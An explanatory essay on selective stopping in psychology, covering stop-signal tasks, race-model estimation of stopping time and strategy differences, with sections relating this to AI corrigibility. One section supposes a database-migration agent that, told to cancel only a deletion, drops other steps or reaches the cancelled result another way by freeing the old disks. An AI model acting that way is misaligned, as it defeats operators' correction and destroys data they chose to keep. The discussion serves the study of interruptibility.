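# Whether selective interruption of an agent's actions is one capability or several

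## What is being stopped, and what would count as one capability

Selective interruption means stopping some of an agent's actions while the rest continue, or stopping in response to some signals but not others. *Investigating the role of contextual cues and interhemispheric inhibitory mechanisms*, a brain-stimulation study, gives the example of a cyclist who turns a corner and meets a pothole. The cyclist may brake for a deep hole but ride over a shallow one or, with enough practice, may stop pedalling but keep steering. A beginner may stop altogether. Psychologists have studied all three kinds of stopping in the laboratory, mostly by having people hold back a button press at the last moment.

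A related question faces the engineers who build AI agents, systems that carry out jobs of many steps with software tools. They want an operator to be able to cancel one step of a job without ending the job. In psychology, van den Bosch observed in *Neural Mechanisms of Action-Selective and Stimulus-Selective Stopping* that researchers have used quite different tasks under the name "selective stopping", as if they all measured the same form of control. The shared name encourages people to treat stopping as a single ability that a person or a machine has more or less of.

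### The stop-signal task and its selective versions

Most of the evidence on people comes from the stop-signal task. *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data* (Bissett, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version, which 103 healthy adults performed in a brain scanner. On each trial, the participant sees a moon, an oval, a trapezoid or a rectangle, and should quickly press one key for two of the shapes and another key for the other two. On 40% of trials, a star appears around the shape a fraction of a second later, and the participant should then press nothing.

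The time between the shape and the star is the stop-signal delay. Stopping is harder when the delay is longer, because the response is further along by the time the star appears. The computer adds 50 milliseconds to the delay after each successful stop and subtracts 50 after each failure, so that people stop about half the time. This is simple stopping, in which people should cancel the whole response whenever the star appears.

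The stop-signal task tests cancelling because a signal to act comes first on every trial, so a response is normally in preparation when the stop signal arrives. Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, a review of the field, contrast it with the go/no-go task, in which a person sees either a "go" or a "no-go" stimulus and chooses from the start whether to act or refrain.

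A successful stop produces no key press, so researchers have to estimate how long the stopping process takes. They call this estimate the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) and calculate it using the independent race model, in which a go process and a stop process run without affecting each other and the first to finish determines the outcome. SSRT averaged 270 milliseconds among the 88 participants whose data passed the quality checks of Bissett and colleagues.

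Stimulus-selective stopping uses two kinds of signal. The shape might turn one colour, which means stop, or another, which means carry on. The second, called an ignore signal, is about as rare and eye-catching as the stop signal, but the participant should press the key as planned. Science of Behavior Change's *Stimulus Selective Stop Signal Task* compares this with stopping at a red light and driving on at a green one. The participant now has to tell two signals apart while a response is already under way.

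Response-selective stopping means stopping one response, or one part of an action, while another continues. Some authors call it motor-selective or action-selective stopping. The term covers two designs that make rather different demands.

In the first design the action has two parts. In *Comparing anticipatory and stop-signal response inhibition* (Wadsley, Cirillo and colleagues, 2023), forty people watched four bars on a screen. When two of the bars turned black, the participant pressed two keys together, one with each hand. On some trials both bars then turned cyan, and both hands had to stop. On others only one bar turned cyan, and the hand on that side had to stop while the other still had to press. The hand that continues usually presses late, and researchers call this lag the stopping delay.

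In the second design, the participant plans a single response on each trial, rather than a two-handed action, and either cancels all of it or carries it all out. Bissett and colleagues kept their shapes and their star but made one of the two keys "critical". Participants had to stop if the star appeared when they were about to press the critical key, and go ahead if they were about to press the other one. The selectivity lies in this rule for when to stop. Because the star always looks the same, participants have to check which key they were about to press.

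This makes the critical-response design, in one respect, closer to stimulus-selective stopping than to the two-handed press that shares its name. A star that comes with the non-critical key works much like an ignore signal. It also slows responses as an ignore signal does. Responses with the non-critical key took 613 milliseconds on average when a star appeared and 579 when none did. Some people found it easier to drop the rule. Bissett and colleagues recommend excluding anyone who did not reliably respond on more than half of the non-critical star trials, because such a person was in effect doing the simple task. Findings about the hand that continues have no direct counterpart here, since there is no second hand to delay.

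### Cancelling one step of an agent's plan

In AI safety, a corrigible system is one that cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would ordinarily have reasons to resist (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, *Corrigibility*, 2015). It would have those reasons because an agent pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if it is switched off. Nayebi (2026) restates the aim as a system that stays amenable to "correction, shutdown, or modification" if it goes astray. A corrigible agent should also not seek interruption, so *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists not causing the shutdown button to be pressed as well as not preventing it.

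On these definitions shutdown is only one kind of correction, but it has received most of the attention, including in law. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects that talk of stop buttons and kill switches presents stopping as binary, a single change from running to not running. The EU AI Act refers to a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required the capability for a "full shutdown". Perez also recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order restricted a service and did not involve an agent's plan, but the case shows that a selective instruction can have a total effect when there is no way to carry it out selectively.

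Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer database to new servers. It has to copy the data, redirect customers' requests to the new copy, and then delete the old one. While it is still copying, an operator decides that the company should keep the old data for now and tells the agent to cancel only the deletion.

A full shutdown is an interruption that ends everything the agent is doing. It would save the old copy. It would also leave a half-filled database on the new servers and the move undone. If it came a little later, in the middle of the traffic switch, some customers might be writing to one copy and some to the other, which is a worse state than either the beginning or the end of the job. (Perez notes the same danger in process plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the very release that it was meant to prevent.)

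The operator asked for a partial interruption, which cancels or suspends part of the plan and leaves the rest in force. The agent should finish the copy, switch the traffic and leave the old data where it is.

An agent that shuts down correctly on command might still fail at selective interruption. One failure is spillover, the loss or delay of steps that the interruption was meant to leave alone. For example, the agent might abandon the traffic switch along with the deletion, or put it off for a day. Another is substitution, reaching the result of a cancelled step by another route. The agent might follow the operator's literal instruction and never run the delete command, yet release the old disks for reuse, so that other data soon overwrite the old copy of the customer records.

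### Four meanings of "one capability"

Someone who says that two kinds of stopping are one capability might mean that they use the same mechanism, that they take the same time, that people who are good at one are good at the other, or, in a designed system, that a guarantee about one also applies to the other. These claims are easy to confuse, but nearly any combination of them can be true while the rest are false.

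A shared *mechanism* means that the same brain process suppresses actions in both tasks. Van den Bosch predicted that, in an experiment mixing the two kinds of selective stopping, performance and stopping-related brain activity should both differ between them if they form two constructs, and neither should differ if they form one. That is a fair test, though overlap in brain activity is rather weak support for a single mechanism. According to Weber and colleagues, unexpected events in general engage many of the brain regions that researchers link to stopping, so two tasks may activate the same region merely because both contain a surprise. Interfering with brain activity would provide stronger evidence. Weber and colleagues also report that stimulating certain frontal areas slows stopping without affecting the starting of actions. If stimulation at one site impaired only stimulus-selective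 stopping, and at another site only response-selective stopping, a single mechanism would be hard to defend. If every disturbance impaired both about equally, a single mechanism would be much more plausible.

Equal *speed* is easier to check but is weaker evidence of a single capability. By the usual estimate, selective stopping is often slower. Participants in Bissett and colleagues' study took 337 milliseconds to stop in the critical-response task and 270 in the simple one. In *When holding your horses meets the deer in the headlights* the gap was smaller, about 276 milliseconds for selective stopping and 254 for complete stopping. But other measures of speed give a different result. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, so it can detect responses that a person began and cancelled before any visible movement. *A unified account of simple and response-selective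 inhibition* (2024) reports on 28 people who made two-handed presses. As Weber and colleagues summarise it, both muscle recordings and a mathematical model of the task showed that stopping was equally fast whether one hand or both had to stop.

If the speeds really are equal, the result fits a single mechanism, and Gronau and his co-authors built their account around one. But Weber and colleagues point out that two distinct mechanisms could also act on the muscles with the same latency. A real difference in speed wouldn't prove that there are two mechanisms either, since a single one may start later when the person has more to work out first.

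Another criterion is *individual differences*. If people who stop quickly in one task also stop quickly in the other, the two abilities vary together. A difference in average speed is not evidence against this. If selectivity slowed every participant by exactly 67 milliseconds, the difference between the averages that Bissett and colleagues found, the correlation between the tasks would be perfect. A strong correlation would be evidence for one ability in this sense, but general alertness could also produce it, and a good study would have to rule that out. It also would not settle whether the tasks use the same mechanism. Weber and colleagues report that scores on the go/no-go and stop-signal tasks load strongly on a single statistical factor, yet brain imaging suggests that the two tasks rely on overlapping but distinct networks.

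A weak correlation is harder to read, because unreliable scores cannot correlate strongly with anything. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task A × reliability of task B)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. With a reliability of 0.5 in each task, two abilities that were in truth identical would show a correlation of only 0.5. This matters here. Weber and colleagues cite work in which both SSRT and the EMG measures had low reliability from one occasion to another, although they were consistent within a session. So a low correlation between tasks that people did on different days, as most participants in the Stanford study did, would not tell us much. A low correlation within one session, with good reliability for both measures, would be real evidence that the abilities differ.

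For a designed agent, "one capability" can have a stricter meaning, based on guarantees. Suppose engineers have proved that the database agent will always shut down when told to. Full shutdown and partial interruption are one capability in this sense if this guarantee implies, with no further assumptions, that the agent will also drop the deletion on request, complete the copy and the switch, and not get rid of the old data by some other means. A derivation would support this claim, but a single counterexample would defeat it, however many trials go well. The implication might also hold in only one direction.

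Even if shutdown and selective interruption use the same mechanism, an agent that can shut down may not be able to stop a single action. Its software may well have one routine for cancelling a step, which runs once to cancel a deletion and on every step to shut down. When asked to stop only the deletion, the agent could still cancel the wrong step, or later plan a new one with the same effect.

### Where tasks with the same stopping process can differ

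Weber and colleagues divide stopping in response to a signal into turning attention to the signal, judging whether it calls for a stop, selecting a response and suppressing the movement. Stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) is measured from the moment the signal appears, so it includes whatever the person has to do before suppression begins. Two tasks can involve the same suppression but differ in any of the other steps.

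Detection is the simplest case. Sebastian, Rössler and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Architecture of Selective Stopping Strategies*, point out that in stimulus-selective tasks a person must attend to a salient stop signal before they can complete the inhibition. When the signal to act is visual, people generally stop faster to a sound than to something they see, and scalp recordings suggest that this is mainly because the brain processes sounds sooner. When the signal to act is a sound, the advantage reverses. An experimenter can therefore change the SSRT by swapping a coloured shape for a beep, but that is no reason to conclude that people have separate stopping abilities for beeps and colours. Differences between groups can mislead in the same way. In one analysis that Weber and colleagues describe, children with ADHD had a typical stopping speed no slower than that of other children but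 more very slow stops, which suggests lapses of attention.

The choice of what to stop also varies between tasks. It depends on the colour of the signal in the stimulus-selective version, on the key the person was about to press in the critical-response version, and on which side of the screen has changed in the two-handed version. These choices probably take different amounts of time, and simple stopping doesn't require one.

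Continuing with the rest of an action is also separate from stopping part of it, since continuing can improve while stopping does not. In a study of two-handed presses by Salomoni and colleagues, covered in the same review, knowing in advance what would have to stop reduced the stopping delay in the hand that carried on but did not change the speed of stopping. Van den Bosch's brain scans offer more tentative support. Stopping one hand produced more activity in areas that plan movements than stimulus-selective stopping did. He attributed the extra activity to reprogramming, since a person who has prepared a two-handed press must now make a one-handed one. He found no sign that the stopping itself differed.

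The 67-millisecond difference between Bissett and colleagues' two tasks could therefore be the time it takes to check a star against a planned key press, with the stopping process itself no slower. The difference could also come from error in the estimate, because the accuracy of the SSRT depends on the race model, which researchers devised for simple stopping.

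## How to measure a stop, and how to tell when the measure fails

Researchers infer the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) from the responses that people fail to stop and the responses they make when no stop signal appears. Whether the 67-millisecond gap between simple and critical-response stopping is real depends on how researchers make this inference, which relies on the independent race model that Logan and Cowan published in 1984.

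### The race model and the integration method

In the model, the signal to act starts a go process and the stop signal starts a stop process. A response escapes when

go time < stop-signal delay + SSRT

and otherwise the person presses nothing. Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues (2014), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, explain why a race seemed a good description. At the same delay, slow responders stop more often than fast ones. The difference often disappears when researchers plot success against the time remaining, meaning the person's usual go time minus the delay. If success depends on the time remaining, stopping presumably takes a fairly definite time of its own.

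Researchers calculate that time from a person's go times and how often the person fails to stop. Suppose the go times, on trials without a stop signal, are spread evenly from 300 to 700 milliseconds. When the stop signal comes 250 milliseconds after the go stimulus, the person still responds on 37.5% of trials. According to the model, these responses are the fastest 37.5%. The go times cover a range of 400 milliseconds, so the slowest of these responses came at 300 + 0.375 × 400 = 450 milliseconds. The stop process must have finished then, and it started at 250 milliseconds, so the SSRT is 200 milliseconds.

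The integration method ranks go times and counts up from the fastest, because real go times are not evenly spread. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019), written by more than forty stop-signal researchers, gives the example of a person with 200 go trials who responds on 45% of stop trials. The stop process finishes at the 90th fastest go time, and subtracting the average stop-signal delay from that time gives the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). Go trials without a response are assigned the slowest recorded go time, because the go process was evidently not fast on those trials.

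Many studies use a shortcut and subtract the mean delay from the mean go time. If the computer adjusts the delay until stopping fails half the time, the delay in the example settles at 300 milliseconds, and 500 − 300 again gives 200. But the shortcut works here only because the go times are symmetrical. Real go times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which raises the mean and therefore the estimated SSRT. Two tasks with identical stopping could therefore seem to differ because one produces more slow go responses. Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, report that gradual slowing over a session also inflates the shortcut's estimate, while it lowers the integration method's, and that applying the integration method to short blocks of trials removes the error.

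The race model makes three predictions that researchers can test without knowing the SSRT. People should respond on more stop trials as the delay grows, since the stop process starts later. Their failed stops should be faster on average than their go responses, because only fast responses finish before the stop process does. And failed stops should get slower as the delay grows, since a longer delay gives slower responses time to finish. In the example, failed stops at a delay of 250 milliseconds take between 300 and 450 milliseconds and average 375, while go responses average 500. At a delay of 350 milliseconds, failed stops average 425.

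All of this uses go times from ordinary trials as a stand-in for go times on stop trials, which nobody can observe in full. This requires context independence, meaning that the go process has the same distribution of finishing times whether or not a stop signal appears. The model also assumes stochastic independence, meaning that on any one trial, the speed of the go process does not help predict the speed of the stop process. The same factors can still affect both processes. As Matzke and her co-authors stress, a harder go task might slow both without violating the model's assumptions.

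### When a stop signal starts nothing

Suppose 10% of stop signals fail to start the stop process, perhaps because the person's attention has wandered. In these cases, called trigger failures, the go process runs alone and the person always responds. On the other 90% of stop trials, the person still responds 37.5% of the time. The overall response rate on stop trials is therefore 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.375 = 43.75%. The integration method then puts the end of the stop process at 475 milliseconds and the SSRT at 225 milliseconds, even though the stop process is no slower than before.

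The same arithmetic at other delays gives the figures below. Without trigger failures, the estimated SSRT would be 200 milliseconds in every row.

| Stop-signal delay (ms) | Responses, no trigger failures | Mean failed stop (ms) | Responses, 10% trigger failures | Mean failed stop (ms) | Estimated SSRT (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.5% | 325 | 21.25% | 407 | 235 |
| 250 | 37.5% | 375 | 43.75% | 404 | 225 |
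| 350 | 62.5% | 425 | 66.25% | 436 | 215 |
| 450 | 87.5% | 475 | 88.75% | 478 | 205 |

Failed stops are still faster than the average go response of 500 milliseconds at every delay, so the most common test of the race model would not detect the problem. The third prediction does fail at the short delays, where failed stops average 407 milliseconds at a delay of 150 milliseconds and 404 at a delay of 250. Adjusting the delay from trial to trial would not fix the problem either, because the delay would settle at about 278 milliseconds and the estimate would be 222.

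If people fail to react to a stop signal more often when they also have to judge it, as in selective stopping, their SSRT will be longer even if they suppress movements just as quickly. In the example, every 10 percentage points of trigger failures add 25 milliseconds, so the selective task would need about 27 points more trigger failures than the simple one to produce a gap of 67 milliseconds. Weber and colleagues describe such trials as infrequent, so trigger failures are more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it.

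Trigger failures are easiest to see when the stop signal appears together with the go stimulus. In the example, the stop process would then finish at 200 milliseconds, well before the fastest go response, so any response would point to a trigger failure. Verbruggen and colleagues suggest adding some of these trials and leaving them out of the SSRT calculation. They caution that the brain may stop an action in a partly different way when the two signals coincide.

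### When the stop signal changes the go process

Context independence fails if the stop signal itself affects the response that the person is trying to stop. Suppose the signal distracts the person and delays every go response by 40 milliseconds. At a stop-signal delay of 250 milliseconds, only 27.5% of responses would then escape, and the integration method would give an SSRT of 160 milliseconds instead of 200, even though stopping was no faster.

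In *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021) looked for such effects in about 860,000 trials from 675 people across 25 experimental conditions. They subtracted the go response time on the trial just before each failed stop from the response time on the failed stop, so that slow drifts in speed over a session would cancel out. Under the race model, the difference should be negative, and most negative at the shortest delays. At delays under 200 milliseconds, it was positive on average, meaning that people responded later when they failed to stop than when there was no signal. Trigger failures cannot explain this, because a go process that runs alone takes no longer than an ordinary go response.

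People rarely fail to stop at short delays, which leaves few trials to analyse, and only 6 of the 25 conditions showed a statistically significant violation on their own. In an experiment designed for the purpose, with 24 people and eleven fixed delays, failed stops were slower than go responses at 0, 50 and 100 milliseconds, but significantly so only at 0. The main evidence is an analysis that pooled all the conditions, and its result held when Bissett and colleagues removed the four stimulus-selective ones. However, their test can miss large errors in the model's predictions. At a delay of 150 milliseconds, the model in the example predicts failed stops at 325 milliseconds. If they came at 450, the model would be wrong by 125 milliseconds, but the test would not detect the error because failed stops would still be faster than go responses.

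Short delays are also common, with about 40% of the stop trials in these data having delays of 150 milliseconds or less. The violations tended to be larger in selective tasks, perhaps because telling signals apart interferes with the go response. They averaged 69 milliseconds in a response-selective task and 36 in simple stopping. In one comparison, they averaged 55 milliseconds in a stimulus-selective task and −1 in simple stopping. Bayesian tests were inconclusive about whether these differences were real.

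Bissett and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that at short delays the two stimuli may merge in perception or compete for limited processing capacity because they arrive so close together. In that case, researchers could drop the short-delay trials. The second is that the stop process may sometimes be weak at any delay, so that it slows a response without cancelling it. A weak stop that begins early has longer to slow the response, so the effect would be obvious only at short delays. Dropping those trials would then hide the problem without solving it. Preliminary simulations of each explanation produced the observed pattern.

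Removing delays under 200 milliseconds made the SSRT shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions. That alone is weak evidence of a violation, since the estimate also falls with delay in the table above, where context independence holds perfectly. Ordinary variation in the speed of stopping has the same effect, as Matzke and colleagues explain. It is more worrying when short delays change a study's conclusion. In one dataset, people seemed to stop faster when stop signals appeared on 40% of trials than when they appeared on 20%, but only those whose delays were mostly short showed the difference. But *Proactively Adjusting Stopping: Response Inhibition is Faster when Stopping Occurs Frequently* later reported the same effect with an easier go task, in which people responded to arrows, and four separate checks, including the one from the 2021 paper, found no violation.

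Researchers also disagree about how widespread the violations are. In a 2026 conference poster, *Context Independence Assumption In the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, Donzallaz, Godmann and colleagues report no systematic violations across 109 conditions from public datasets and conclude that the task remains a robust tool. Both groups could be right if the violations occur only in some people, at some delays or in some versions of the task. Even finding no violations across many simple tasks would be weak evidence that a new selective task has none.

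Some violations come from the design of the task. In the stop-signal task of the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a large American project, the stop signal replaced the arrow that told children which way to respond. The shorter the delay, the less time they had to see the arrow. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* recommends showing the arrow for a fixed time and adding the stop signal around it. A telltale sign in that study was that children chose the wrong direction more often on failed stops, as one would expect if they had not seen the arrow properly. (The example task in the consensus guide also replaces the arrow.)

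Even in a sound design, group averages can fit the race model when the data from many individuals do not. In *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task*, 32 people compared numbers and sometimes had to stop. For the hardest comparisons, failed stops averaged 550 milliseconds and go responses 571, as the model predicts. But the reported test statistic (t = −0.80) implies that the difference had a standard deviation of nearly 150 milliseconds across participants. If the differences were normally distributed, about 44% of participants had failed stops that were slower than their go responses. For the easiest comparisons, where the group difference was statistically significant, the figure would still be about a third. Some of these reversals would be noise, since each person contributes a limited number of failed stops. Still, an average SSRT for the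 group would include many people whose own data give little reason to trust the estimate.

### Other ways to time a stop

The integration method reduces stopping to one number. Bayesian models estimate the whole distribution of SSRTs instead. The version that Matzke and colleagues describe assumes that go times and stop times both follow a bell curve with a tail of slow values, and describes each with three parameters: μ and σ for the centre and width of the bell, and τ for the tail. Mean SSRT is μ + τ. For a failed stop at time t, the model computes

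probability density of a go response at t × probability that the stop process has not yet finished at t

and for a successful stop it adds up all the ways in which the stop process could have finished first. The best-fitting parameters are those that make the observed mixture of failed and successful stops most probable. Newer versions also estimate the rate of trigger failures.

The extra detail can change how we interpret a result. Matzke and colleagues cite a study in which practice lowered μ in children but raised τ. The children's typical stop became faster, while their slow stops became slower or more frequent. A single average would have combined the two changes.

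These models need about 250 stop trials for one person. If the model treats the participants as members of a group, 25 people with 100 stop trials each are enough. It then pulls extreme individual scores towards the group's average, which makes the estimates steadier when data are scarce. But the models still assume context independence, so they don't protect against the violations that Bissett and colleagues found. Weber and colleagues add that nobody has yet developed a suitable model for many of the more complex stopping tasks.

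EMG times a stop from muscle activity, without relying on the race model. In *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025) recorded from finger muscles while people pressed keys. On some successful stops, the muscle had begun to contract before the person cancelled the press. The researchers counted these bursts if they exceeded 10% of the usual peak on go trials, and timed when each burst began to decline and when it ended. Both times came before the SSRT.

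According to Weber and colleagues, muscle activity in healthy young adults typically starts to fall about 160 milliseconds after the stop signal. This delay is shorter than most SSRTs, partly because it excludes the time between the muscle contraction and the button press, which depends on factors such as the button's stiffness. Like the SSRT, it includes the time a person needs to notice and judge the signal.

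EMG also captures only some stops. If a person cancels a response before it reaches the muscle, there is no burst to time. Failed stops are also excluded, and they presumably include many of the slowest stop processes. Weber and colleagues say it is unclear whether leaving out the stops with no burst biases the measure, but it could complicate comparisons between tasks. If people respond more cautiously in a selective task, fewer of their responses may reach the muscle before they stop, and the measured trials would be a different selection from those in the simple task.

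Stopping is easier to observe in a longer movement. In a second experiment, Ray Chaudhuri and his co-authors had people push a computer mouse about 10 centimetres towards a target. Earlier work with the same task had found that people interrupt the movement before the target on about 96% of stop trials. The time from the stop signal to the cursor's peak speed therefore estimates how long stopping takes without a race model, and it agreed closely with the SSRT across participants. Counting the few movements that continued to the target could measure trigger failures directly. But the peak-speed measure covers only stops made after the arm is moving, whereas most evidence on selective stopping comes from key presses that people cancel before they happen.

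### How far to trust a person's score

SSRT and EMG times both have low test-retest reliability, so it is hard to justify treating either score as a stable trait. An experimenter can still compare two kinds of stopping within a session, because both measures are consistent over that period.

The number of trials also matters. In simulations by Verbruggen and colleagues, 50 stop trials per person were enough to compare groups under good conditions, but they warn that this may not be enough to measure individuals. Many studies of selective stopping want something more delicate still, namely how much selectivity slows each person. They obtain it by subtracting one SSRT from another, and the subtraction adds the errors of both. If scores in the two tasks are equally spread out and equally reliable,

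reliability of the difference = (reliability of each task − correlation between tasks) / (1 − correlation between tasks)

If each task has a reliability of 0.7 and their scores correlate at 0.5, the difference between the scores has a reliability of only 0.4. This reliability falls further as the two abilities become more closely related. A study might therefore find that how much selectivity impairs performance is unrelated to any other measure, only because it measured the impairment too poorly.

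### Checks before comparing two kinds of stopping

Before attributing a difference in SSRT to a difference in stopping, researchers should take the following steps.

1. Compare failed stops with go responses for each person in each condition, counting wrong and premature responses too. Verbruggen and colleagues advise against calculating an SSRT wherever failed stops are slower. A pass in simple stopping does not carry over to the selective version. In *Restart errors reaction time of a two-step inhibition process*, a study of nine people, the average times were in the right order when participants had to stop everything, but only in some of the conditions that required them to stop selectively.

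2. Repeat the comparison at each delay if there are enough trials, and report how many delays were under 200 milliseconds in each task. If one task has many more of them, reanalyse both over the range of delays that they share.

3. Set limits on poor performance before collecting data. The consensus guide recommends no SSRT for anyone who responds on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials, and a limit on missed go responses that suits the study.

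4. Estimate trigger failures separately for the two tasks, with zero-delay trials or with a model that allows for them.

5. Keep the same people in both conditions, and report the result with and without exclusions. Someone with fast go responses and slow stopping will tend to have short delays, so a rule that removes people with short delays leaves a sample of slower responders and better stoppers.

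6. Where possible, record EMG in the same session, and report how many successful stops showed a muscle burst in each task. If the SSRTs differ but the EMG times do not, trigger failures and violations of the race model are the explanations to rule out before anyone proposes a second stopping process.

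## How people stop to one signal and ignore another

People usually have a longer stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) when only some signals call for a stop. Science of Behavior Change reports two explanations from researchers. Judging the signal may compete with the go response for limited mental capacity, or people may adopt different strategies to cope with judging and stopping at once. If strategies differ, an average SSRT from a stimulus-selective task mixes times from different strategies, which makes a comparison with simple stopping harder to interpret.

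### Three ways to do the task

Suppose a person is about to press a key when a circle appears. A red circle means stop and a green one means carry on. In *Selective stopping?*, Bissett and Logan (2014) distinguish three ways to handle this.

The person can work out the colour first and stop only if the circle is red, while the go process continues unaffected. Bissett and Logan call this independent discriminate-then-stop. In dependent discriminate-then-stop, the person also works out the colour first, but doing so slows the response under way. In stop-then-discriminate, the person stops whenever a circle appears, then checks the colour and restarts the response if the circle is green.

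Researchers infer each person's strategy from three average response times: for go responses when no signal appears, for failed stops, and for responses after ignore signals. The figures below are for a person whose go responses average 500 milliseconds.

| Strategy | Failed stops (ms) | Responses after ignore signals (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discriminate-then-stop | 460 (faster than go) | 500 (same as go) |
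| Dependent discriminate-then-stop | 540 (slower than go) | 560 (slower than go) |
| Stop-then-discriminate | 460 (faster than go) | 580 (slower than go) |

The race model predicts failed stops at 460 milliseconds. If judging the signal does not affect the go process, an ignore signal should not affect the response. If judging slows the go process, responses after ignore signals come late, and failed stops can be slower than ordinary go responses even though they come from the fast end of the range. A person who stops to every signal has fast failed stops, because nothing slows the go process before the stop takes effect, but responds late after ignore signals, because many of those responses had to start again. Failed stops at 540 milliseconds with ignore responses at 500 would fit none of these three patterns.

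Bissett and Logan had people stop to one signal and ignore another, and varied which of the two was more common. When the signals were equally likely, some people showed the stop-then-discriminate pattern and others the dependent pattern. When stop signals were more common, most people stopped to every signal. When ignore signals were more common, most showed the dependent pattern. This adjustment is sensible because stopping to every signal causes more unnecessary stops when ignore signals are more common. If three signals in four mean stop, one stop in four is unnecessary, and if the proportions are reversed, three in four are.

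Few people used the independent discriminate-then-stop strategy, although researchers had commonly assumed that everyone did. Bissett and Logan therefore doubted that "selective stopping" was a good name for what their participants did, because most either stopped to every signal or, by being selective, disturbed the response they were supposed to leave alone.

Children seem to behave quite differently. *Selective Inhibitory Control in Middle Childhood* applied Bissett and Logan's procedure and placed 80 children in the independent group, 12 in the dependent group and 20 in the stop-then-discriminate group. The researchers could not classify another 21. The figure of 20 is probably a misprint for 28, because the paper's breakdown by age has 22 younger and 6 older children in that group, and a total of 120 classified children matches its statistical tests. With that correction, two-thirds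 of the classified children used the independent strategy, which Bissett and Logan seldom saw.

The children may have approached the task differently, or the task itself may have encouraged a different approach. The rule for sorting people into groups could also contribute. The independent pattern requires ignore responses to be no slower than go responses. If researchers count ignore responses as slower only when the difference is statistically significant, people with noisy data will tend to be classified as independent by default.

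About 34% of the younger children stopped to every signal, compared with 11% of the older ones. Weber and colleagues note that researchers have used stimulus-selective tasks to track how stopping speed changes over the lifespan. If strategies change with age, some of the change in SSRT could reflect when people judge the signal rather than how fast they suppress a movement.

### What three averages can hide

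The sorting works best if each person uses one strategy throughout. Someone might work out the colour first on half of the ignore trials, responding at 500 milliseconds, and stop first on the other half, averaging 580. Their average ignore response, at 540 milliseconds, is still slower than their go responses, so they look like a person who always stops first.

Individual response times can help show whether a person switches between strategies, but two peaks in them do not prove it. In *Evidence for selective adjustments of inhibitory control in a variant* (2021), response times after a signal to continue had two separate peaks, which suggests that people held back on some trials and not on others. But a person who tried to stop to every signal would also produce two peaks, because on some of these trials they would respond before the stop process finished. For example, half of the responses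 might escape stopping and average 460 milliseconds, while the other half are stopped and restarted, and average 700.

Misjudged signals cause a different error. Suppose a person stops to every circle but sometimes mistakes a red one for a green one and restarts the response. These late presses count as failed stops. If they make up a third of the failed stops and average 700 milliseconds, while the rest average 460, failed stops will average 540. The person will then appear to use dependent discriminate-then-stop, although judging the colour never slowed the go process.

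Failed stops can also be slow for reasons unrelated to telling signals apart. Bissett and colleagues found slow failed stops at short stop-signal delays in simple stopping too. Before calling someone's pattern dependent, it would therefore be safer to check that the same person's failed stops are fast in a simple stopping task with similar delays.

### One strategy that looks like two

Verbruggen and Logan (2015), in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, suggest that the dependent and stop-then-discriminate patterns may not come from different strategies. In four experiments with 48 people each, they varied how hard it was to judge the signal.

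In the first experiment, participants pressed one key if a digit was below 5 and another if it was above. On a quarter of trials, a red or blue circle or square appeared to the left or right of the digit. A cue at the start of each trial, such as "RED CIRCLE", identified the valid signal. If that signal appeared, participants had to stop their response to the digit and press a key for the side where the signal had appeared. They had to ignore the other three signals. The valid signal stayed the same throughout for half of the participants and changed every four trials for the other half. The later experiments used chequerboard patterns as signals, and in two of those experiments the valid pattern could change on every trial.

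Verbruggen and Logan could use the second key press to measure control without relying on the race model. This was useful because the model's assumptions failed and they decided not to calculate an SSRT.

Failed stops were 43 milliseconds faster than go responses on average when the valid signal stayed the same, and 7 milliseconds slower when it kept changing. Even with a changing signal, failed stops were slightly faster than go responses in two of the four experiments, but the difference between the constant-signal and changing-signal groups was clear. Ignore signals slowed responses by 93 milliseconds in the constant-signal group and 130 in the changing-signal group. They also raised error rates above those on go trials, by 4 percentage points in the first group and 7 in the second.

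Even the fastest responses, made about 150 to 200 milliseconds after the signal, were slowed. Stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) in similar tasks is about 250 to 350 milliseconds, so Verbruggen and Logan concluded that the signal was interfering with the go process well before anyone could have finished stopping.

The researchers then sorted their participants by strategy. Most people with a constant signal seemed to stop first and judge the signal later, while most people with a changing signal seemed to judge it first. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the changing signal was harder to judge and stopping first would have given people more time.

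Capacity sharing would explain this even if everyone used the same strategy of judging the signal first. The go process would slow down during the judgement because both draw on the same limited capacity, and a harder judgement would slow it for longer.

An example shows how this could produce both patterns. Suppose go times are spread evenly from 300 to 700 milliseconds and a signal arrives at 250 milliseconds. Suppose also that the go process runs at half speed while the person judges the signal, and that suppressing the movement then takes another 100 milliseconds.

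If the judgement takes 100 milliseconds, every response comes 50 milliseconds late and the stop process finishes at 450. Failed stops average 400 milliseconds and ignore responses average 550, compared with 500 for go responses, which is the stop-then-discriminate pattern. If the judgement takes 300 milliseconds, the stop process finishes at 650. Failed stops then average 525 milliseconds and ignore responses about 638, which is the dependent pattern. The person did the same thing in both cases, except that the judgement took longer in the second.

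Verbruggen and Logan's account also explains why simple stopping disturbs the go process less. When every signal means stop, there is almost nothing to decide. They suggest that simple stopping may work as a "prepared reflex", which takes effort to set up but little effort to carry out when the signal appears. In support, they cite studies in which making the go task harder did not slow simple stopping. If they are right, much of the difference between simple and stimulus-selective stopping comes from deciding whether to stop.

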